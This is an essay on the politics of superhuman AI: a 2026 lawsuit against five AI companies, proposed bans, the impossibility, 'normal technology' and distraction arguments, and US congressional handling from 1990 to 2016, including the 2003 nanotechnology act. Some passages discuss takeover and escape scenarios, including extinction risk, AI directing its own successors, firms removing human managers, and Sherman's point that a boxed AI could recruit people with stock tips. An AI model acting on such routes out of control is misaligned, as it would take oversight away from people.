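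On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking limits on AI without waiting for a treaty or a new law. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to forbid these companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want an order against letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable systems.

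They are suing under California's law against unfair competition, arguing that the companies are creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's policy of developing frontier AI safely. According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), they also cite a state law that bars a developer from defending itself by saying that its AI caused the harm on its own. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

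The lawsuit uses the companies' own words, which makes it awkward for them to call the danger imaginary. But a judge would have to decide what "more capable" means, which is the problem that perplexity was supposed to solve, and the order would bind only the five companies. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, seems to recognise these limits. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* reports that he also wants government inspections and an agreement with China.

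A lawsuit is also an odd way to give the public a choice, because a single judge would decide. The plaintiffs can answer that elected legislators wrote the laws judges apply, and can change them if they dislike the result. Some elected officials have gone to court too. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values.

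| Proposal | What it would ban | Who would impose it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | The most dangerous technologies and the knowledge behind them | Governments by treaty, scientists by oath | No date or condition |
| MIRI | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then other states | When the council agrees to amend it; members would review it every three years |
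| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it |
| 2026 lawsuit | More capable systems at five companies, and research that AI runs by itself | A California court | In Aroneanu's words, when the technology is "under control" and Americans "have a say and a stake" |

### Where the two sides part

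Some of those who want a ban would accept nonhuman successors of the right kind, so the dispute is not simply between people who value humanity and people who value intelligence. Yudkowsky has argued that a future without people could be worth having if the minds in it cared about things like love, curiosity and fun. He fears that a superintelligence built with present methods would care about none of these, and might fill the galaxy with something as pointless as calculating machines.

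Moravec's case for welcoming the machines therefore depends on an assumption nobody has established, that they will inherit what people care about, as children do. Human children share their parents' biology as well as their culture, and a machine could learn all of human culture without wanting to continue it.

Sutton can avoid the problem only by treating greater intelligence as an achievement regardless of its use. Someone who holds that view has little reason to regret a galaxy filled with calculators, though few people would call that a success. At the other extreme, a committed Terran would reject even kind and curious machines if people no longer ran the Earth. Evidence about how AI systems turn out might lead Moravec and Yudkowsky to agree, but it would not change the Terran's mind and might not change Sutton's.

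The other disagreement is about permission. Yudkowsky's *Principles* of 2001 required anyone who worked towards the Singularity to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. Someone who expected the machines to exterminate people had to expect to die too. This rules out selfishness, but it does not mean the rest of humanity has consented. Passengers have a right to object when a bus driver takes a mountain road too fast, even though he is also risking his own life.

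In his 1990 essay, de Garis imagined sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences alone. This arrangement separates the two disagreements. If Earth were safe from the artilects, nobody could complain that the Cosmists were risking other people's lives. The only remaining question would be whether artilects were worth creating, and most Terrans could leave the Cosmists to answer it for themselves. De Garis thought some Terran politicians would still refuse the arrangement, because the artilects might come back.

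There is no such planet, so whoever builds a superhuman machine decides for everyone. Sutton accepted in the 2025 interview that people should enter such changes voluntarily. That is hard to reconcile with a few companies bringing about succession without most people's agreement, and it puts him closer to the signatories of the 2025 statement than his talk of inevitability suggests.

Those who want to build can reply that a ban also makes a decision for everyone. As Yudkowsky pointed out, people die during every delay, about 55 million a year. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence would end all deaths at once if it went well, and that it carried a 10% risk of killing everyone. Removing that risk would save 800 million expected lives, as many as would be lost during a delay of fourteen and a half years. A longer delay would do more harm than good if only people now alive count,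 but a much longer one is easy to justify if future generations count as well, because extinction would prevent all of their lives.

This is a serious argument against an endless ban, but it does not give anyone the right to take the gamble privately. Patients may accept a dangerous operation that could save their lives, but a surgeon may not perform it on people who have refused. The acceptable delay in this calculation also depends heavily on the size of the risk, falling to about a year and a half at 1%.

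People can usually lift a ban later, but they might never be able to undo the creation of a superhuman machine. De Garis asked in 1990 whether a ban should last forever, or whether a permanent ban would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe if it deprived humanity of most of what it could have become. The advantage of a ban over building the machine depends on whether people could meet the conditions for lifting it. Scientists may never reach a broad consensus about a machine that nobody is allowed to build, so a government that adopted the 2025 statement would also have to allow enough safety research for them to reach one.

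## The view that the danger should stay off the political agenda

People who want licences, bans or court orders assume that superhuman AI is likely enough to deserve politicians' time. Many people disagree, for different reasons. Some think superhuman AI is impossible, or so remote that planning for it is pointless. Others expect AI to transform society, but no faster than institutions can adapt. Still others object that talk of extinction serves the companies that spread it and draws attention from the harms AI already causes.

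Debates often run these views together, but someone can hold one and reject the others, and each leads to a different policy.

### Arguments that machines cannot match people

Vinge accepted in 1993 that the Singularity might never happen, and cited the philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, whose arguments could explain why.

Searle imagined a person in a locked room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules and passes back answers that would satisfy a native speaker, but understands none of them. Computers also only follow rules, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to understand anything.

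Searle's example assumes that the answers are perfect, so his argument is about whether a machine understands and puts no limit on what it can do. A machine that designed weapons or planned a coup would be just as dangerous if it understood nothing. No test of AI's abilities could prove Searle wrong, but his argument is no reason for politicians to worry less.

Penrose did claim that there was a limit to what computers can do:

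1. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable.
2. A human mathematician can see that this statement is true.
3. The mathematician must therefore be doing something other than following those rules. The same holds for any other set of rules, so no computer program can reproduce mathematical insight.

Penrose suspected that neurons exploit a physical process that ordinary computers lack. The second step of the argument is weak because Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and mathematicians could hardly check that for rules complicated enough to describe their own brains. Vinge had a simpler answer, which the writer Damien Broderick reported in *Excerpts from The Spike*. If the brain uses such a process, engineers can learn to use it too, though it might take them some extra decades.

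Vinge also predicted what would happen if Searle or Penrose was right. Hardware improvements would begin to level off early in the 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware improvements did not level off, and a single AI chip now outperforms the fastest supercomputer of 2003.

More recent versions of the argument are about language models. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI "just a word guessing program", and other left-wing writers who think such programs cannot understand anything. Language models do learn by predicting text, but that is the task developers set, and it does not limit what a model may have to work out to do the task well. For example, it is hard to predict the next line of a correct proof without being able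 to follow the proof.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues made a more careful case, which Henry Farrell, who has written with her, summarises in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Programmable Mutter). Gopnik's group compared language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have already learned. Because models learn from text that people wrote about the world, rather than by acting on the world and seeing what happens, as children do, the group expected them to be poor at discovering anything new.

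### The 1998 symposium on Vinge

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity covered so much ground that they rarely tested any one idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and in September 1998 they opened the discussion to everyone on the Extropian mailing list for two weeks.

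The critics mostly doubted what Vinge expected to follow from human-level AI, though few thought that such AI was impossible. Hanson pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up progress in chips, because the design work had become harder too. Alexander Chislenko, who studied complex systems, warned that a million times more memory and speed might only turn a simulated insect into "a lot of very fast insects". The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and questioned whether superintelligent machines would want to rule.

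Max More, the philosopher who wrote the *Principles of Extropy*, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of others, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough to become visibly more productive.

In a mailing list discussion of the same point, Finney thought new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, so that some people would rush ahead while others held back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. He estimated that even if computers did most of the world's problem-solving, progress might double only every two years, and he doubted that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

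An economy that doubled every two years would still grow by about 41% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy now.

Vinge himself ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely outcome, after a very sudden Singularity, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large systems. He illustrated this with a mock law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law, raising hardware power from a million units to a trillion would only double the software's effectiveness.

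Vinge suggested watching how people built their largest systems. If they kept writing them line by line, he would bet on stagnation. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably coming. Developers of today's leading models train them rather than writing out their rules, so his test points towards the Singularity.

### What AI could do by late 2026

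The most striking recent results are in mathematics, the subject Penrose chose. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the calls for regulation that followed. A month earlier, a Claude model had found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The model did this without human help, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

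*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, gives a broader count. During this wave of AI results, mathematicians and machines settled 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than were settled from 1992 to 2025.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on more ordinary work, using real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent succeeded if its result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

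These results refute any version of the impossibility argument that denied machines could do original intellectual work. Gopnik's group was wrong to expect so little discovery, at least in mathematics. But mathematicians don't need laboratories, so the proofs are weaker evidence about sciences that depend on experiments. Penrose could also reply that a computer-checked proof follows fixed rules, and that his argument concerned truths beyond any such rules. That would save his philosophical claim, but not the hope that only humans would be able to do deep mathematics.

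The results also don't show that AI is already superhuman in nearly all intellectual work. Fable 5.2 still fell short on almost six in ten freelance projects. In late November, Mowshowitz found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its users wanted. Andrew Maynard, who studies technological risk, describes in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* how he spent two days writing an academic paper with Anthropic's Fable 5. The model saved him several weeks, but he disliked the result enough to spend three more days rewriting it. He then began to wonder whether his own version was better.

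Some critics object that the idea is too vague to legislate about. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists many researchers who dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, an overview of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) argues that without a precise definition of intelligence, predictions of superintelligence cannot be a legitimate basis for policy. But a legislature can regulate what a system does, such as breaking into computers or designing its successor, without defining intelligence.

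If superhuman AI were impossible, a law that banned only superhuman AI would be harmless, because it would never apply. An indirect limit, such as MIRI's proposed ceiling on training, would do harm, because it would forbid many useful models and prevent no disaster. If superhuman AI were possible but remote, as officials also maintained for years, governments could reasonably wait, provided they kept watch and decided beforehand which results would change their minds. The Remote Labor Index suggests they might not have long to act on such results. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

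### Institutions as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed a position much like More's in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They reject the habit of treating AI as a separate species, whether as saviour or destroyer. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

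Institutions can slow the effects of AI, as they do in medicine. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take eight years, and applying more intelligence to discovery could not shorten that.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use medicine to criticise two opposite mistakes. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles in medicine, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and his co-authors would instead ask how to speed up drug testing without making it unsafe, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

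They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

The results of 2026 do not refute most of this position. A proof can pass a computer check in an afternoon without changing how hospitals or courts work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent could do a freelancer's job, but not how many clients would hire it. The rise in the index's score from 2.5% to 41.3% does suggest that the obstacle to AI's use is shifting from what AI can do to what people let it do, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

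But obstacles don't slow everyone equally, so AI's harms may spread faster than its benefits. A hospital needs approval before it can rely on an AI system, but a criminal doesn't. Fraternité's *Le techno-utopisme de l’IA et les menaces apocalyptiques détournent l’attention* describes a case from October 2026. The security company Wiz had used AI tools to find critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the web. Developers quickly published a fix, but attempted attacks multiplied, and the governments of France, the Netherlands, Denmark and Finland took some of their websites offline.

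Competition may also weaken the obstacles. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's views and not the company's, describes a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manage money better than people can. If human managers only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong reason to remove them, and rival firms have the same reason to remove theirs. In the drug example, if discovery took no time, testing would account for the entire delay, and drug companies would press much harder to weaken the testing. Laws and professional rules can resist such pressure only while people are willing to defend them.

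Hospitals' slowness to adopt AI matters least inside an AI company. A developer that used its models to build better models would not have to wait for the public to adopt anything, and it could change its own procedures overnight. The strongest protection there is AI's inability to do open-ended research, which Kapoor and colleagues tested. They plan to repeat the test regularly, which makes sense because their reassuring conclusion depends heavily on the result.

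Kapoor and colleagues would still give politicians plenty to do. They want serious reform of institutions and many kinds of defence against AI's risks, and they call resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, the most neglected kind. After the PHP flaws, that might mean helping small organisations install urgent fixes and keeping essential services running without the web. These measures would be useful whether or not anyone builds superhuman AI, but they cannot help with a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. Relying on them alone therefore means betting that the early shocks will be small enough to learn from.

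### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

The distraction argument is older than the current wave of AI. In 2016, researchers warned that misguided fears could divert resources from AI's real problems. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports 2022 interviews in which experts thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from more pressing issues. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics point to present harms such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, fake pornography, surveillance and the loss of work.

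*Big bang, low bar* (2024) is a reply to the *Nature* editorial. Its title expresses the sensible principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less evidence people should need before they investigate it. This principle justifies investigating the danger from AI, but it does not yet justify passing a law.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the distraction occurs. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes.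 Those in the second judged how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third judged all three.

Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right, the reading should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

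| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

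The experiments give good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or unemployment. They don't show what years of such headlines would do, or how talk of existential danger affects the people who set political agendas. Parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings, so they may have to choose between topics even when citizens worry about both.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) concluded that speculation about existential risk from AI makes it harder to regulate the harms AI causes now. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their search ended in September 2024, before most of the results described above, and it excluded the books and online essays in which much of the debate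 takes place. Their criticism of the papers may well be fair, but it does not show that the danger is small.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Grba argues that the leading companies' warnings make them look responsible, while the licences they propose would keep out competitors. He adds that if engineers say they are building something so unsafe, people should question their professional ethics instead of admiring their candour. He also repeats a complaint that scholars of existential risk are too unrepresentative to be democratic.

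The evidence on whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction is mixed. They may gain when their leaders discuss it in general terms, since it makes their products sound immensely powerful. But they have been much less keen when it led to a bill with penalties. Bareis and colleagues cite California's SB 1047 as an example of existential-risk thinking in politics. It would have required safety tests and made large developers legally liable. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

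If the distraction argument is right, governments should enforce laws against discrimination, fraud and unlawful surveillance before they write new ones for machines that don't yet exist. They should also get their information about AI from independent testers, because companies choose which dangers to emphasise. Maynard makes a related point about "orphan risks", which fall outside the companies' safety frameworks even though the companies map other risks with surprising care.

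None of this requires governments to ignore superhuman AI. Some measures could address both its dangers and the present harms of AI. For example, an inspector who can test a model for its ability to attack computer networks could also test it for bias. Where the two compete for money or time, a legislature could give present harms their own agency and budget, so that work on extinction risk wouldn't take resources from them.

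## How seriously governments took the danger from 1990 to 2016

Between 1990 and 2016, few people in government raised the subject of superhuman AI, so legislatures had little chance to decide how much attention it deserved. Officials spent heavily on AI during those years but rarely asked what would happen if the research succeeded completely.

Every proposal for licences or bans assumes that governments can notice this kind of danger before it is visible, and their record is evidence of whether they can.

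### What governments wanted AI for

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason with logical rules on many processors at once. The ministry wanted Japanese companies to lead the computer industry instead of following IBM. Other governments feared that the plan would work. In 1983 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started its Strategic Computing programme, on which it spent about a billion dollars over a decade. DARPA promised the army a driverless vehicle, pilots an automated assistant, and naval commanders a system to help them manage battles. Britain responded to Japan's project with its Alvey programme, and the European Community with ESPRIT.

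By the early 1990s much of this work had disappointed its funders. The Fifth Generation project produced no machine that businesses wanted to buy, and DARPA had moved money from AI to faster computers. The successes were narrow. For example, a planning program helped the US military schedule transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA later said the savings had repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

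An official who read Vinge's essay in 1993 would have known AI as a useful technology whose researchers promised too much. NASA had co-sponsored the symposium where Vinge spoke, but that did not make his forecast government policy, and NASA had no authority over AI research outside the agency.

The Office of Technology Assessment studied emerging technologies for Congress. In 1991 it published a study of miniaturisation that covered Drexler's ideas about molecular machines, and in 1992 Drexler testified about them to a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore. Congress closed the office in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. After that, members who wanted to learn about a distant technology had to rely mostly on hearings, where each member gets about five minutes to ask questions.

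### Why Congress acted on asteroids

In the same decade, Congress took up large asteroid impacts, another danger that could end civilisation and that nobody alive had experienced. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. In 1990 the House of Representatives asked NASA to study how to find and deflect such asteroids. In 1992 a NASA committee proposed a network of six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

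In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. That month the House science committee asked NASA for a plan to search for near-Earth asteroids. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of those wider than a kilometre within ten years, and it reached the target only slightly late.

Asteroids were an easier subject for legislators than AI for three reasons. First, scientists understood the physics and could estimate the risk. The 1992 committee was concerned with impacts that would kill at least a quarter of humanity, which astronomers expected about once every 500,000 years. For a population of 5.5 billion, that averages 2,750 deaths a year, more than airliner crashes caused in a typical year at the time.

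A person's chance of dying in such an impact was about 1 in 20,000 per century. By the same arithmetic, a 1 in 20,000 chance of superhuman AI killing everyone within a century would have meant the same expected number of deaths and deserved equal attention. Many of Vinge's readers would have put the chance far higher, and many of his critics would have put it at zero. Astronomers could settle a disagreement like that by counting craters and asteroids, but AI researchers had no comparable data.

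The second advantage was that searching for asteroids did not restrain anyone, because no company made money from them and no army wanted to use them. Governments, however, were paying for AI research because they hoped to gain from it, so a warning about where it led was also a criticism of their own programmes.

A cheap first step, the third advantage in dealing with asteroids, was also available for AI. Congress could have paid a dozen people to test what the best AI systems could do each year and report how fast they were improving. They could have started without knowing whether Vinge was right, just as NASA looked for asteroids without knowing that one was coming.

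Even with asteroids, NASA made its main commitment only after the world had watched the impacts on Jupiter, which were spectacular enough to serve as a warning and hurt nobody. The closest equivalent in AI was IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion in 1997, which most people reasonably saw as a development in chess rather than a warning about AI.

### The hearing of 9 April 2003

Superhuman AI came up in the House science committee as a side issue in a debate about nanotechnology. Sherwood Boehlert, the committee's Republican chairman, and Michael Honda, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, had introduced a bill to fund nanotechnology research, and the committee held a hearing on the technology's social effects (House Committee on Science, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). A briefing paper for members cited Joy's essay in *Wired* and said many experts considered his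 predictions science fiction. It also mentioned *Prey*, Michael Crichton's new novel about deadly swarms of tiny robots.

The committee heard four witnesses:

- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI pioneer who had written two books on intelligent machines
- Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice University that studied the effects of nanotechnology on health and the environment
- Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute
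- Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, which she had co-founded

They spent most of the two hours on the toxicity of very small particles, on machines that copy themselves, and on whether social scientists should have any influence over engineers. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, opposed giving social scientists that influence and criticized bureaucracy as wasteful.

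Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, then said in his five minutes that intelligence was "the most explosive thing in the universe", since it had produced the nuclear bomb. Less than a decade passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons and the first efforts to stop their spread. The Iraq war was three weeks old, and the defence secretary was briefing members in another room. Sherman described the war as an effort to stop the wrong people from doing the wrong kinds of science, so he thought it odd to call controlling science foolish. He also pointed out that when a more intelligent kind of human last appeared, it met the Neanderthals, who then died out.

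After his time ran out, he asked each witness how many years it would take for some branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than that of any known human. He told them to pick a number large enough that no one could hold them to it.

| Witness | Answer | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 26 years | 2029 |
| Colvin | 45 years | 2048 |
| Winner | "Actually, I hope never" | None |
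| Peterson | 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |

These were quick answers to a half-joking question, and only Kurzweil had worked in AI, so they are poor evidence about when superhuman AI would arrive. But they show that three witnesses, including a cautious chemist, told a committee of Congress that it could arrive within the lifetime of most people in the room. The earliest of their dates is now about two years away and seems much more plausible than it did in 2003.

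Winner was the only witness who objected to the goal. He thought the public would be profoundly distressed to learn that researchers were working towards a successor species, and he asked why taxpayers should fund it. Kurzweil replied that people with implants for deafness or Parkinson's disease already had computers in their heads, and that the technology would enhance humans rather than replace them. Peterson said she was surprised that the question had come up.

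Nobody asked what Congress should do if Kurzweil was right. Boehlert reminded everyone that Sherman had offered to buy lunch, and the next member asked about genetically modified crops.

Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice University, later asked Colvin whether nanotechnology researchers really wanted to create a species beyond humans. She said such concerns were "very, very far out", and that nobody could study them accurately because the future could go in so many directions. She wanted the money spent on near-term harms to health, which she considered real and measurable.

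Kurzweil gave a good reply, though to a different question. He argued that scientists were reluctant to look more than one or two generations of technology ahead, but that these generations were getting shorter. A generation once lasted as long as a human generation, but by 2003 it lasted two to four years, and he expected it to last one or two by 2013. A development five or six generations away might then arrive in less than a decade.

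Colvin was right that nobody could predict the details. Kurzweil himself expected engineers to reach superhuman intelligence by copying the workings of the human brain, which is not how companies built today's leading models. But a government can prepare for something without knowing exactly how it will happen, as it does when it stores vaccines or trains firefighters. Colvin's argument is therefore a good reason to spend most of the money on toxic particles, but a weaker reason to spend none on AI.

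David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, came closest to discussing a ban. He cited two past bans on experiments. Many people think the nuclear test ban treaty has done good, he said, but the Church's treatment of Galileo did not. He said most questions fall between the two, and that it was legislators' job to draw the line because being a scientist does not give anyone "a stronger vote".

### How the question became law

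The nanotechnology bill that Boehlert and Honda introduced in February 2003 required research on "societal and ethical concerns" but did not mention AI. When the committee met to amend the bill three weeks after the hearing, Sherman proposed that these concerns include the possible development of nonhuman intelligence. His colleagues agreed by voice vote, according to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). They also accepted his proposal for a study, with AI among its topics, of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines.

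Sherman and Bell then asked the government to spend at least 5% of the nanotechnology budget on social and ethical research, the share that the Human Genome Project had set aside. The committee voted this down after what Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) called a "spirited back-and-forth". The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so the set-aside would have been about $118 million, or $39 million a year. That sum would have had to cover AI along with toxicology, employment and every other concern.

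Sherman publicly argued that the vote was short-sighted. In The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), he asked whether people would recognise "a 900-pound entity with two 50-pound brains" as one of them. He also thought scientists owed the public more warning than Einstein had given Roosevelt. Such remarks got him into the newspapers but also made it easy for colleagues to treat the subject as entertainment.

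The full House debated the bill on 7 May. Sherman told members that new levels of intelligence might become humanity's protector or competitor, or might simply keep people as pets. He said these problems would not arise that decade but would take more than a decade to think through. The Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) shows that he was also filling time. He promised to drag out his remarks until other speakers arrived, then announced that his "effort to stall has been successful". Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, said some of the concerns about nanotechnology seemed to belong to science fiction, but the possible effects of small particles on health were very real.

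The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19. After the Senate approved its own version in November, President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003. The wording on AI had become more exact along the way:

| Stage | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Bill of February 2003 | No mention of AI |
| House bill of May 2003 | "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" |
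| Act of December 2003 | "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |

U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) may be the first American law to mention AI more capable than people. Under the Act, the national nanotechnology programme must ensure that officials consider the use of nanotechnology to develop such AI and to enhance human intelligence. The programme must do this by setting up research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, making its research centres work on them, combining that work with the technical research as far as possible, and holding public discussions.

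The clause has little force because officials can comply with it merely by thinking about the subject. It gives no agency the power to stop or delay anything, reserves no money for AI, and specifies no result that would require a response.

It also covers AI only where nanotechnology helps to produce it. That made some sense in 2003, when Kurzweil and others expected microscopic devices to help scientists map the brain. But companies built today's leading models by training neural networks on very advanced but conventional computer chips. The Act defines nanotechnology as work on things with "fundamentally new molecular organization", which would probably exclude most of those chips and certainly excludes the training methods. A nanotechnology office could therefore have done everything the clause requires and still overlooked the development of these models.

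Yudkowsky predicted that politicians who worried about nanotechnology would soon notice AI and regulate both. They did notice AI, but Congress regulated neither. The law instead authorised $3.7 billion over four years to develop nanotechnology faster.

### What happened to the study

The Act required the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to review the nanotechnology programme every three years. The first review, due by 10 June 2005, also had to include a single study of responsible development. Congress listed six topics for the study: self-replicating machines, the release of such machines into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and AI.

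The House had wanted to allow six years for this study. In *Notable Points of the US "21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act"*, an article for a Japanese government research institute, Okuwada (2004) noted that the final law cut the time to about a year and a half. Okuwada thought that terrorism and the SARS epidemic had changed the mood in Congress while it was considering the bill, and that Americans had begun to fear that a few able researchers could make the plots of horror films come true.

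The shorter deadline might suggest that Congress considered the matter urgent, but it also gave one committee eighteen months to cover six large subjects and carry out a general review of a programme that spent nearly a billion dollars a year. The council published the review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. *A Matter of Size* mainly concluded that nobody could yet predict how far molecular manufacturing would go, and that the government should do more research on how nanoscale materials affect health and the environment. These conclusions about nanotechnology were sensible, and they gave Congress no reason to return to AI.

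Few people outside Congress noticed the clause on AI. The American Institute of Physics's summary of the new law, *Presidents Signs Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), covers the budgets, the advisory panel and a centre for studying social effects but leaves out AI. The National Science Foundation, which was to receive 47% of the money, did record Sherman's question in its summary of the hearing, *House Science Committee*, and gave the range of answers as 25 to 45 years.

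The U.S. Code still requires a study of AI. Congress last amended that passage in January 2017, when it moved the reviews from every three years to every four by replacing "triennial" with "quadrennial" throughout. As a result, the law now calls for the study as part of the "first quadrennial review", more than a decade after the original deadline. Nobody seems to have considered then whether the study might have become more useful.

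### Sherman's argument for planning early

In March 2007, *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*, a study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee, reported that some observers expected the Singularity after 2020, when intelligent machines might start making discoveries too complex for people. The study treated this as an interesting forecast and proposed no measures. Sherman, who by then chaired a House subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, still thought the prospect needed a plan.

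He set out his view in a speech to a healthcare conference that December, and updated the text in 2013. Sherman (2007), in *Engineered Intelligence*, ranked the creation of superhuman intelligence above even the spread of nuclear weapons. Like Good, he expected a "positive feedback loop" in the design of intelligent machines. He did not think keeping a malevolent computer in a box would make it safe, because some people would gladly act for it in return for a good stock tip. This objection is simpler than Vinge's, since it depends only on one corruptible person.

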